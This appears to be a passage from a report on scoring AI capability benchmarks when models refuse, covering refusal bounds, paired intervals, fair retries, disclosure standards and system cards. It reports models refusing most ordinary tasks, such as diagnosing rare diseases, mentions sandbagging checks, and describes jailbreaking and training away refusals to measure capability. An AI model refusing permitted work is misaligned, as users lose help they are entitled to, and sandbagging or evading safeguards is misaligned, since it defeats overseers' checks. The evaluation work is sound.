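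*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, shows how badly a comparison based only on answered tasks can go wrong. It gave AI agents 203 life-science tasks in three groups: checking data, verifying analyses and proposing hypotheses. Fable 5 answered 108 of the 181 checking and verification tasks but only 2 of the 22 hypothesis tasks. The researchers left it out of the ranking and reported its scores alongside the share of tasks it had answered.

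Fable 5's higher score on the analysis tasks comes from which tasks it answered. It scored 83.8 on those tasks, while Claude Opus 5 scored 81.7 on all the analysis tasks. Huang and colleagues also built a composite by using Opus 5's results wherever Fable 5 had none, and it scored 79.1. The composite differs from Opus 5's results only on the tasks Fable 5 answered, so Fable 5 must have done worse than Opus 5 on those tasks, on average and by the benchmark's weighting.

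Huang and colleagues warn that refusals aren't random just because the refused tasks were not significantly harder than the answered ones, an inference evaluators sometimes make. They measured a task's difficulty by how many points the eight other models lost on it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.309 for the tasks Fable 5 refused and 0.262 for those it answered, a difference well within chance (p = 0.47). Yet Fable 5 refused every task in 12 of 32 families of related tasks and none in 16, so its score left out whole subjects.

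Other benchmarks count refusals as failures. *JMed48k* (2026), a set of Japanese medical licensing questions, does this to keep the number of items the same for every model and to stop a model from gaining by declining the hard ones. That is a good reason to use the rule in any ranking of products. But the rule also counts technical errors and replies the software couldn't read as failures, so readers need separate counts to tell refusals from faults. The resulting score is only a lower bound on a model's ability.

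Evaluators can also publish the analysis under two rules for handling refusals. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, leaves refusals out of its main results and then repeats the analysis with the most common answer filled in. In a capability test, filling in a likely answer would assume what the evaluator wants to find out. Counting all refusals as wrong and then all as right avoids this. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' work, reports such worst-case bounds beside its answered-only estimates, because one grader declined a quarter of a set of items and another declined none of them.

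### A worked example

In this invented example, a chemistry test has 200 short-answer questions. The deployed model refuses 120 of them and gets 48 of the other 80 right. It scores 24% on all questions and 60% on those it answered, with bounds of 24% and 84%.

The evaluator then suppresses the model's refusals. The new version still refuses 10 questions, all among the original 120, and gets 114 right. It scores 57%, with bounds of 57% and 62%. The gap between the two scores is 33 points.

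The suppressed version correctly answers 114 of the 190 items it attempts, or 60%, the same as the deployed model. The two percentages cover different sets of questions, because suppression changed which ones the model answered. A reader who saw only these percentages would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

To explain the gap, the evaluator groups the questions by how the deployed model responded and compares the two versions of the model within each group.

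| Deployed model's response | Questions | Right before | Right after | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 120 | 0 | 68 | +34 points |
| Answered | 80 | 48 | 46 | −1 point |
| All | 200 | 48 | 114 | +33 points |

These figures fit the earlier formula for the gap, *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *d*. The refusal rate *r* is 0.6. The suppressed version's accuracy on the formerly refused questions, *a*, is 68 ÷ 120, or about 57%, counting the ten questions it still refuses as wrong. Accuracy on the formerly answered questions fell from 60% to 57.5%, so *d* is −2.5 points.

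The loss of two right answers among the 80 is a net figure. The suppressed version got three questions right that the deployed model had got wrong, and five wrong that the deployed model had got right. Publishing both numbers is worthwhile because 23 new successes and 25 new failures would also come to −2, but would mean either that the answers vary a lot from run to run or that the method has changed the model a great deal.

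The example depends on the answers being written. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knew nothing about the 120 refused questions would get about 30 of them right by guessing, which would raise its score by 15 points. Evaluators who suppress refusals on a multiple-choice test should therefore report the score that guessing would produce on the formerly refused questions.

### How certain is the gap?

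Both versions answered the same questions, so the evaluator should compare them question by question. For example, *JMed48k* tested models on 2,579 licensing questions with and without the accompanying images, then sorted each question into one of four groups: right both times, right only the first time, right only the second time, or wrong both times. In the invented test, those groups contain 43, 5, 71 and 81 questions, with refusals counted as wrong.

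The 95% interval follows from these counts. Give each question +1 if the model newly got it right, −1 if it newly got it wrong, and 0 if nothing changed. The mean is the gap:

(71 − 5) ÷ 200 = 0.33

The variance of these values is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean:

(71 + 5) ÷ 200 − 0.33² = 0.2711

The standard error is the square root of 0.2711 ÷ 200, or about 0.037. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.072, so the interval runs from about 26 to about 40 points.

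If the evaluator had lost the question-by-question results and treated the two scores as separate samples, the interval would be wider, at about 24 to 42 points. Pairing narrows the interval more when most answers stay the same, as they should on a control benchmark.

The same calculation for the 80 questions the model answered before its refusals were suppressed gives a change of −2.5 points, with an interval of roughly −9 to +4. The test shows no clear sign of damage, but it can't rule out a loss of about nine points.

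These intervals assume that the questions are independent. If the test has 20 laboratory procedures with ten questions on each, a model that misunderstands one procedure may fail all ten, so the evaluator should calculate the interval from the 20 procedures rather than the 200 questions. The intervals also cover only one round of suppression. Repeating the training that removed the refusals might produce a slightly better or worse model, and the evaluator would have to repeat it to measure the difference.

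An interval and a pair of bounds describe different kinds of uncertainty. Adding more questions narrows the interval but not the bounds, because a model that refuses 60% of 200 questions will probably refuse about 60% of 2,000.

### When the control benchmark falls

Suppose the evaluator also runs a harmless control benchmark, and the score falls from 80% before suppression to 76% after it. The method has probably damaged the model somewhat, as several of the methods described earlier did. There are several reasons not to correct for this by adding four points to the chemistry score and reporting 61% instead of 57%.

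The size of the correction depends on whether the loss is measured in points or as a fraction of the original score, and that choice is arbitrary. A fall from 80% to 76% is a loss of four points, or one twentieth of the original score. If the chemistry test also lost four points, its undamaged score would be 61%, but if it lost one twentieth, its undamaged score would be 60%. The two methods would disagree by much more if the fall were larger or the test score lower.

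The damage may also differ between the tests. A four-point correction would be too small if the damage is worse on dangerous subjects, and too large if the damage mainly affects long reasoning and the control consists of long problems.

Finally, the size of the fall is uncertain. If the model newly fails 14 of the control's 200 questions and newly passes 6, its score falls by four points, but the paired interval runs from a fall of about eight points to a very slight gain. An evaluator who added four points back would be correcting for a fall that could well be zero.

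It is better to publish 57% than 61%, because only the 57% is a score that a real system produced. The control scores should appear next to it, with a note that the true figure may be somewhat higher. If the control had fallen from 80% to 50%, no correction would make the result reliable, and the evaluator would need a method that lowered the control score less.

Damage from suppressing refusals can make the suppressed score lower than the deployed one. McCaslin and colleagues note that models with safeguards sometimes outscore versions without them, and cite two chemical and biological tests in an OpenAI model card. An evaluator who finds this should publish the negative gap. The higher deployed score is then better evidence of the model's ability, unless the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

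### Fair retries

Retrying refused items can lower the refusal rate with little effort, but it can also change the kind of score being reported. If a model refuses each item 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, 9% of the items will remain unanswered after two attempts and 2.7% after three.

Refusals are rarely that random. A model might always refuse 20% of the items and refuse each of the others 12.5% of the time. Its refusal rate would also be 30% on the first attempt, but it would still be 20.2% after three. Publishing the rate after each attempt lets readers distinguish the two cases, because the rate keeps falling when refusals are random but levels off near 20% for this model.

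Changing the prompt doesn't always help much either. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases from a list of symptoms, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Okonkwo and colleagues reran the refused cases with a plainer prompt that didn't cast the model as a clinical support system, and it still refused 1,011 of them. In an earlier pilot of that prompt, it had still refused 23 of 25 cases, so a small trial can show that a full rerun is unlikely to help much.

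Fable 5's first diagnosis was right in 39.4% of the 104 cases it newly answered. The other models scored between 20.9% and 27.7% on the full set. Okonkwo and colleagues rightly warn that the 104 cases are self-selected and can't support a comparison across the whole benchmark.

Retries make the comparison unfair when the evaluator retries wrong answers as well as refusals. A model with a 40% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt will get it right at least once in three attempts about 78% of the time. That is a best-of-three score, which isn't comparable to a single-attempt score. If the evaluator gives the suppressed version three attempts and the deployed version one, much of the gap could come from the extra attempts.

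A fair rule is to decide whether a reply is a refusal before anyone grades it, retry only the refusals, and grade the first reply that isn't one. Both versions get the same maximum number of attempts. The evaluator should still report the deployed model's refusal rate on the first attempt, since many users won't try again.

Agent tests need more care because a model that refuses at step 40 and is restarted from the beginning gets another chance at the first 39 steps. The evaluator can avoid this by resuming from the step before the refusal. Where that isn't possible, the evaluator can run the same number of complete attempts with both versions and report the average for each.

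Best-of-several scores are useful in their own right when an attacker could recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer can see whether an exploit worked, so many failed attempts may matter little, but someone with five different recipes for a toxin may have no safe way to find out which is correct. Scoring the model's most common answer over several attempts is closer to the second case. Wallace and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss on their multiple-choice test of tacit biological knowledge, and it didn't improve the score.

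### What must stay the same

A difference between two scores measures the effect of refusals only if nothing else changed. The evaluator should test both versions with the same items, tools, number of attempts, token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write) and grader. Browsing alone added about eight points to gpt-oss's score on tacit biological knowledge, so comparing a deployed model without a browser to a suppressed one with a browser would show a gap unrelated to refusals. If the evaluator has to make two changes, such as switching off the classifiers and adding a tool, they should also run a third configuration with only one of the changes.

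The token budget matters because a suppressed model may write longer replies or get stuck in a loop. A reply that runs out of budget is a failure, not a refusal, and should be counted separately. Each retry should start with a full budget, because a model that had used half its budget on a refusal would otherwise have too little left to answer.

Even when the same grader scores both versions, it can give refusals partial credit. *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of personalised AI, used five language models as graders and later examined 192 replies that declined to answer. Most correctly received the lowest marks, but 9.4% scored 2 or more and 3.1% scored 3 or more, often because the reply recited related facts before declining. Claude Sonnet was the strictest grader of refusals and Claude Opus the most lenient. Partial credit for refusals raises the deployed score and makes the gap look smaller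 than it is, which is another reason to identify refusals before grading and give them zero.

Evaluators should send partial answers to the grader and count them separately. Nine of the 18 frontier models that Weidener and colleagues assessed tended to hedge but still help with biology requests that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. A yes-or-no refusal rate doesn't measure hedging, so if suppression turns 30 hedged answers into full ones, the score may rise by several points with no change in the refusal rate.

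The evaluator also needs to name the exact version of the model, with its release date or snapshot, and to record which model produced each reply. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, the highest of any model at the time, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered the messages that Fable 5's safeguards had flagged, so the score measures the two models together. Okonkwo and colleagues expected the same substitution because Anthropic's release documents describe it, but it never happened in their tests. The interface named Fable 5 as the model in all 1,945 refusals and those questions went unanswered, so their results measure Fable 5 alone.

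How evaluators handle refusals affects a model's ranking. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 did best on the questions it answered itself and stayed at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the ones it refused, but it dropped significantly when evaluators scored refusals as failures. A composite score fairly describes a product that actually passes questions to another model. Its label should include both models' names and the share of items each one answered.

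### Comparing models with different amounts of refusal left

Comparisons between models are harder, because the same method can remove nearly all of one model's refusals and leave many of another's. On the biology prompts that Weidener and colleagues used, direct refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 models before any attempt to suppress refusals.

Suppose Example-1, the invented model from the chemistry test, scores 57% after suppression with 5% of items still refused. A second invented model, Example-2, scores 52% with 20% still refused. Example-1's range is 57% to 62%, and Example-2's is 52% to 72%. The ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't say which model is more capable. Example-2 is behind if it could answer fewer than a quarter of its refused items correctly and ahead if it could answer more than half. Between those fractions, the order also depends on how many of its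 own ten refused items Example-1 could answer correctly.

The best remedy is to continue suppressing Example-2's refusals until its bounds are about as narrow as Example-1's. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can compare the two models on the items that both answered. This is better than comparing each model's accuracy on its own answered items, which made Fable 5 look better than Opus 5 on *DISCERN*'s analysis tasks. But the shared items are only part of the test, probably the part that looks least dangerous, so the evaluator should report this comparison alongside the bounds.

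A comparison between models with equal refusal rates can still be unfair if the evaluator used different methods to suppress refusals, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss but jailbroke competing open-weight models. A jailbreak may lower one model's score by ten points while retraining leaves another's unchanged. Each score should be labelled with the method used and the remaining refusal rate. The evaluator should also say which model the differences in setup probably favour, as Wallace and colleagues did for gpt-oss.

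### A model table and paragraph

The invented results for Example-1 could appear as follows. Reporting standards already cover much of this information, but it is easier to interpret in one place.

| | Deployed | Refusals suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Example-1, release of 3 March 2026 | The same release, retrained to comply |
| Classifiers | On | Off |
| Questions | 200 | 200 |
| Refused or blocked | 120 (60%) | 10 (5%) |
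| Right | 48 | 114 |
| Score over all items (95% interval) | 24% (18% to 30%) | 57% (50% to 64%) |
| Accuracy on answered items | 60% of 80 | 60% of 190 |
| Bounds for the refused items | 24% to 84% | 57% to 62% |
| Control benchmark | 80% | 76% |
| Attempts and tools | One attempt, no tools | One attempt, no tools |
| Token budget per question | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Grader | Two chemists, unaware of the version | The same two chemists, unaware of the version |

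A short paragraph can then give the result in words:

> Example-1 (release of 3 March 2026) scored 24% on 200 chemistry questions as deployed, and it or its classifiers refused 120 of them. With classifiers off and after training to suppress refusals, the same release scored 57%, a gain of 33 points (95% interval 26 to 40). Correct answers to previously refused questions added 34 points, and worse results on the other questions subtracted 1. It still refused 10 questions, so its score without any refusals would be between 57% and 62%. Its score on a harmless control benchmark fell from 80% to 76%, so the training may also have lowered its chemistry score. The evaluators have not adjusted for this.

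## What must reports disclose, and what do they disclose?

Three standards cover how to disclose capability tests run with and without refusals: STREAM, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three are voluntary, although the EU law behind the code is binding. A developer could follow every standard that applies to it and still publish a single score for each test.

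### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM for benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. A reviewer scores a developer's published report against 28 criteria. For each criterion, the report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirements and a full point for also meeting some further ones. Four of the criteria largely determine what a reader can learn about refusals.

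| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had all its safeguards or fewer | If they didn't test the released version, an estimate of how its ability differs |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards were active in each test, and whether the evaluators tried to get around them | How thorough those attempts were, or why nobody made any |
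| Elicitation | A brief account of the prompts, sampling, tools, supporting software and any further training | The training data, how the evaluators designed the prompts, the limits on time and tokens, and the sampling settings |
| Alternative conditions | Results under major changes, such as fewer safeguards or different tools, or a statement that nobody tested any | Clearly labelled statistics for each condition, or an explanation of why there are none |

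Example-1, the invented model, scored 24% as deployed and 57% with its refusals suppressed. If its developer had never run the second test, it could still have met the minimum on alternative conditions by stating that it tested only the deployed version, and earned full credit by adding a reason. The published score would have been 24%. A careful reader would have known that this might be too low, but not that the model could score more than twice as much.

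This is partly deliberate. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly run test can get full marks if it describes the test candidly. Outsiders can then see the weakness and criticise it. McCaslin and colleagues also wanted to avoid giving company safety teams much extra work, and found when writing sample answers that many criteria take only a few sentences to meet. But STREAM doesn't specify what counts as a good enough reason for leaving a test out.

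They do advise developers to test models both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards simulates a user who has bypassed them, for example with a jailbreak. Testing with them shows how much they affect the model's safety and usefulness.

Their sample answers describe an invented company that follows this advice. It tests a "pre-mitigation" version of its model and the "post-mitigation" version that it later releases. It lists three kinds of safeguard and reports that its staff spent 240 hours developing 89 ways around them. For one test with a high refusal rate, they spent another 12 hours on methods made specifically for it. These details are far more informative than a statement that the company "used jailbreaks".

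The sample answers still leave two gaps. The two versions date from different months, so a difference between their scores could come from further training rather than the safeguards. The company also mentions "a high refusal rate" without giving the rate.

Under STREAM, developers "should" disclose how much refusals affected a test, if they did, for example by giving the number of refused items. This is weaker than most of STREAM's other requirements, which use "must". Without that number, a reader can't work out the highest and lowest scores the model might have had if it had answered everything. None of the 28 criteria includes reporting those bounds either.

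Developers get credit only for what they put in the report itself. If a company publishes its refusal counts in a separate research paper but leaves them out of the system card, a reviewer has to treat them as missing. This rule saves readers from piecing together one test from several documents. The one exception is for details that could help attackers, which a developer may instead give to an independent body that vouches for them.

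### How SecureBio applies AEF-1

AEF-1 applies to independent evaluators. SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that helped OpenAI test gpt-oss, belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum and helped write the standard. SecureBio has since assessed several models before their release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

SecureBio asks developers for a snapshot as close as possible to the product, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and for snapshots "without safety filters or safety fine-tuning". With both, it can measure a deployed score and a refusal-suppressed score on the same test. It discloses which configurations it had for each evaluation. If its access was too limited to assess some ability properly, it must disclose this in its public report, along with the likely effect on its judgement of the risk.

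These rules are useful because they require reports to state the configuration for each result, not just for the report as a whole. A reader who sees a low virology score can then check whether the model's refusals were suppressed during that test.

However, SecureBio can only request the version without safety training. If the developer refuses, a report that follows the standard can disclose that SecureBio didn't get that version, but it can't give the version's score.

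SecureBio also keeps control of its analysis and, where public disclosure is appropriate, publishes its own report alongside the company's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It gives only overall statistics, because question-by-question results could help a developer train a model to do well on particular tasks. This policy should still allow it to publish how many questions the model refused and how many of those the model got right after suppression, since these totals don't identify any question.

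### What the EU code requires of its signatories

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Companies that sign it make several commitments about how they test these models.

They must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, for instance through sandbagging. These methods must at least match what the relevant misusers could achieve, and must also match how people are expected to use the model, including its tools.

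Under the rule about misusers, how far a developer has to go in suppressing refusals depends on the access attackers would have to the model. If they could download it and train away its refusals, the developer has to be able to suppress refusals as well as they could. If they could reach it only through a public interface, the developer might match them by using good jailbreaks, which can lower the quality of the answers. The developer of such a model could therefore satisfy this part of the code with a lower score than a helpful-only version would get.

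The code also requires evaluation teams to have enough engineering support to find and fix "software bugs or model refusals" that make capability estimates too low. It thus treats a refusal in a capability test as a measurement fault.

Companies that sign the code must give their evaluation teams adequate access, including, "as appropriate", to the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". They must give the same access to independent external evaluators, whom they must involve unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

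"As appropriate" and "if it exists" give a company some discretion, and this passage doesn't require it to create a helpful-only model for evaluators. But a company without one must still use state-of-the-art methods to bring out its model's abilities, so it would probably have to deal with refusals in some other way.

The code's definition of "model" comes closer to requiring both scores. In systemic risk assessments, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use, so testing only the public product would be incomplete. Signatories must also test how well their safeguards withstand jailbreaks and training meant to remove them. They therefore need to study both what the model can do and what the safeguards stop, though not necessarily with the same set of questions.

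The public may see neither score for a test, even if the EU's AI Office has both. Signatories must give the Office a detailed description of their evaluations and results on request. They must publish a summary of their model report only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the summary need only describe the results at a high level. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

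### Which rules are binding?

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may use other suitable methods to show that they comply with the Act. The Act's rules on general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

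| Standard | Who follows it | Testing with and without refusals | Treatment of refusals | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers, and the evaluators who contribute to their reports | Advises both; a developer that runs no alternative tests must disclose this | Developers should disclose how much refusals affected a test | None |
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Independent evaluators | SecureBio requests both versions and discloses which it had | SecureBio reports any limits on its access | None |
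| EU code | Developers that sign it | Evaluators get the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate | Evaluation teams need the resources to find and fix refusals | A voluntary way of complying with a binding law |

### How three reports measured up in 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. All three were released between April and June 2025, and the researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their main model, or too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

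For most of the tests, two of the three researchers graded the report independently, criterion by criterion, and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, usually by consensus and occasionally by vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finishing. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report, though all three reviewed it.

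They counted how many of the applicable criteria each report satisfied at least partially:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Open-ended ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best result on any test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best result on any test | 5 of 19 |

The three reports did much better when the researchers combined the best parts of each, together partially satisfying 16 of 23 criteria and fully satisfying eight. A company could therefore improve its report a good deal by disclosing what its competitors already disclose. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores on a virology test. Google DeepMind didn't, but it gave margins of error, which the other two omitted.

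No report met the remaining seven criteria, including the one on elicitation. None of the three companies fully described how it tried to bring out its model's abilities, gave a sample question, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

The comparison is limited because Reed, McCaslin and Righetti were applying a standard they had helped write, STREAM, and the companies had written their reports before it was published. The researchers also think reporting has become more detailed over time. The results are best taken as a record of good practice in early 2025.

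Reed and colleagues also show that a disclosed test condition can still mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio later used a harder version that requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But a reader of the system card could easily have concluded that the newer model was no better at virology. Similarly, "tested with safeguards on" is accurate but may not alert readers that the model might have left half the questions unanswered.

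Reed and colleagues suggest that all three companies may have left out the details of elicitation because they could help attackers or be commercially valuable, though the companies didn't give these reasons themselves. OpenAI gave a general warning in its o3 report that "evaluations represent a lower bound for potential capabilities". That is correct, but it doesn't help readers judge whether better elicitation would add one point or sixty.

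When developers have explained themselves, they have usually explained a particular choice of method. For example, Anthropic explained why it used an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6 in its tests with people, and OpenAI explained why it didn't score closed models' refusals as zero. Neither explanation justifies leaving out a refusal count, which evaluators can produce from answers they already have.

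### From "pre-mitigation" to "helpful-only"

OpenAI used to publish some of its scores for a model both before and after safety measures were applied. Its first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy for handling dangerous capabilities, called for risk ratings at both stages. The o1 system card therefore gave results for "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" versions of the model. Readers could see where the post-mitigation version did better, as it did in two of the chemical and biological tests.

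The paired scores were convenient, but their labels were vague because "mitigation" can mean refusal training, a classifier or an attempt to make the model forget hazardous material. Removing refusal training or a classifier reveals what the model can already do, while undoing the forgetting may involve teaching it the material again. Readers therefore need to know which of these mitigations the "pre-mitigation" version lacked. The paired scores also don't show how often either version refused.

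By the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it was using the term "helpful-only", which is more precise because it describes the model's behaviour rather than its stage of development. But the labelling of individual results had become less clear. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 mentions helpful-only versions, supporting software and special prompts "where relevant" without specifying which tests used them. Readers therefore can't tell whether refusals might explain a low score.

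OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, from the same month, showed that clearer reporting was possible. It gave separate results for each change to the model and identified tests on which the original model never refused. OpenAI had a stronger reason to report this breakdown for an open-weight model, but it would be just as useful for a closed one.

OpenAI also changed how it uses the results. Reed and colleagues report that under the second version of its framework, from 2025, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance to show when a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. They would like OpenAI to publish these thresholds. A threshold is hard to interpret without knowing which version of the model it applies to. For example, a deployed model that refuses 60% of the questions on a test can't cross a 50% threshold, however capable it is.

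### What system cards disclosed in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation by November 2025. Anthropic, one of the eight, has since published system cards that show how its disclosures have changed.

| Developer | Model | Helpful-only version | Can readers match it to particular results? |
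|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Used in tests of weapons risks | To the field, at least |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Several snapshots used in automated tests of weapons risks | No; Anthropic gives the highest score from any snapshot |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Used in a test of influence campaigns | Yes, for that test |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (2025) | Used "where relevant" | No |
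| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | None listed | – |
| Meta | Llama 4 (2025) | No elicitation methods mentioned | – |
| xAI | Grok 4 (2025) | No elicitation methods mentioned | – |

The institute also found no mention of elicitation methods for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Meta, xAI and the three Chinese companies may have used such methods without reporting them. The omission is still serious for open-weight models such as Llama 4 and R1, because anyone can train them to stop refusing, and their developers can't recall the copies if the result is dangerous.

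Google DeepMind gave more detail about other kinds of elicitation than about refusals. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reported making 10 to 50 attempts at each cybersecurity challenge and 50 at each test of deception. For machine-learning research, it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours. Such figures help readers judge how hard a company tried to get a good result, but a model that firmly refuses a task may refuse it on every attempt.

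The rows for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe what these companies disclosed in 2025, and at least two of them have released several generations of models since. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and three new Gemini 4 models from that month. The rows don't show whether the documentation for these newer models has the same gaps.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic went beyond naming a helpful-only version and checked whether refusals or sandbagging had affected its tests of dangerous capabilities. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from tests of the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots. It then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, look for refusals, deliberate errors and half-hearted help.

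This check can catch problems that a count of refusals would miss, such as deliberately wrong answers. But Anthropic calls it "lightweight", and it can't replace a refusal rate for each test. Suppose the sample contained 20 refusals, or 2%. They might be spread over all the tests, or they might all come from one short virology test and make up most of its answers. The sample also mixes transcripts from the helpful-only version and the final model, so if the helpful-only version rarely refused, the overall rate would be lower than the final model's.

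In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are split the same way as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the executive summary of their system card, Anthropic assessed the risks of Mythos 5.1, the less restricted of the two. This is the better choice for judging what the model could do. But most people can use only Fable 5.1, so the deployed score for the public would have to come from it.

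The summary also says that both configurations have the strongest cyber capabilities of any Anthropic release, then explains that Fable 5.1's classifiers will block some harmless and borderline cyber work. The capability claim about Fable 5.1 makes sense only if it refers to the underlying model, not the product. A hurried reader could easily think it describes what the public can get Fable 5.1 to do.

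Three weeks later, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Its executive summary labels some results clearly enough for readers to tell whether they concern ability or willingness. The ability result comes from a test of how well a model could plan and run a secret influence campaign. Anthropic used "a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training", which did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The willingness result comes from tests of how the model behaves as an agent, which Anthropic ran without the extra safeguards it applies in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in that comparison.

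The summary concludes that Opus 5.5 could help with known chemical or biological weapons but not with new ones, and that it equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. For these results, Anthropic doesn't specify whether the evidence came from a helpful-only version, a version with its classifiers off or the finished product, and the summary gives neither a second score nor a refusal rate. A few words on the version tested would be worth including even in a summary, because many readers go no further.

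Some important results in these cards don't come from benchmarks and need different disclosures. For the system card on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, teams of specialists tried to complete difficult scientific projects with the model's help. In passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic acknowledges that the teams had "significant operational issues", which it attributes more to particular products and tools than to the model's ability. This disclosure is useful because readers learn that the results may be too low for reasons unrelated to refusals. But thezvi complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear how high a result would have triggered its next level of biological safeguards. Reed and colleagues found the same omission in all three reports from 2025.

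Companies also publish refusal figures that readers can't use to interpret a capability score. TecAdmin reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests. That could mean a fall from 20% of requests to 9%, or from 2% to 0.9%. The figure also covers legitimate requests in general, so the classifiers might still block most items on a test of dangerous-looking chemistry questions.

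Even when a company discloses that safeguards were disabled, others can omit this when they repeat the result. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 when it tested them on CVE Rediscovery. TecAdmin's article says that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5, without mentioning this condition. The figure matches the models' scores, but a reader would naturally assume that customers could get these results from both models. Opus 5.5 is sold with cyber classifiers that block some of this kind of work, so the difference between the products could be larger or smaller than the difference between the models.

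## What does each score say about risk?

To judge a particular risk, a reader needs a score for the version of the model that the attacker could get. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous capabilities, applies this rule to the company's own tests. Under it, evaluators should estimate the full ability that the attacker they have in mind could extract from a model, using its most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds. If OpenAI plans to release the parameters, evaluators should also consider training the model further, because attackers will be able to do the same.

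| Threat | Most relevant score | What else a reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts an open request to the public product | Deployed score | How often a second attempt or a rewording works |
| Someone tries hard to get past the product's safeguards | Refusal-suppressed score, as a guide to what they could gain | A test of how hard the safeguards are to beat |
| An approved customer misuses a less restricted version | The score of that version | How the developer checks and monitors customers |
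| Someone downloads or steals the parameters | Refusal-suppressed score, with and without extra training in the field | The attacker's skill, data and computing budget |
| The model takes harmful actions without authorisation | Refusal-suppressed score for its ability | Simulations of how the unaltered model behaves |

Attackers can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its deployed score is poor evidence of how dangerous it is. For example, the original gpt-oss scored about 0% on openly dangerous biology questions.

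Some protections are harder to remove than refusals. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes safeguards that shape a model's behaviour from those that limit what it knows, for example by filtering its training data. Filtering should lower both scores.

A hosted model runs only on machines that the developer or its partners control, so an attacker has to get past the safeguards and avoid a ban. The refusal-suppressed score helps show what the attacker could gain by doing this, but it doesn't measure how difficult it would be.

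The added risk also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology prompts. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones in capability, and argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive alternatives are free to download.

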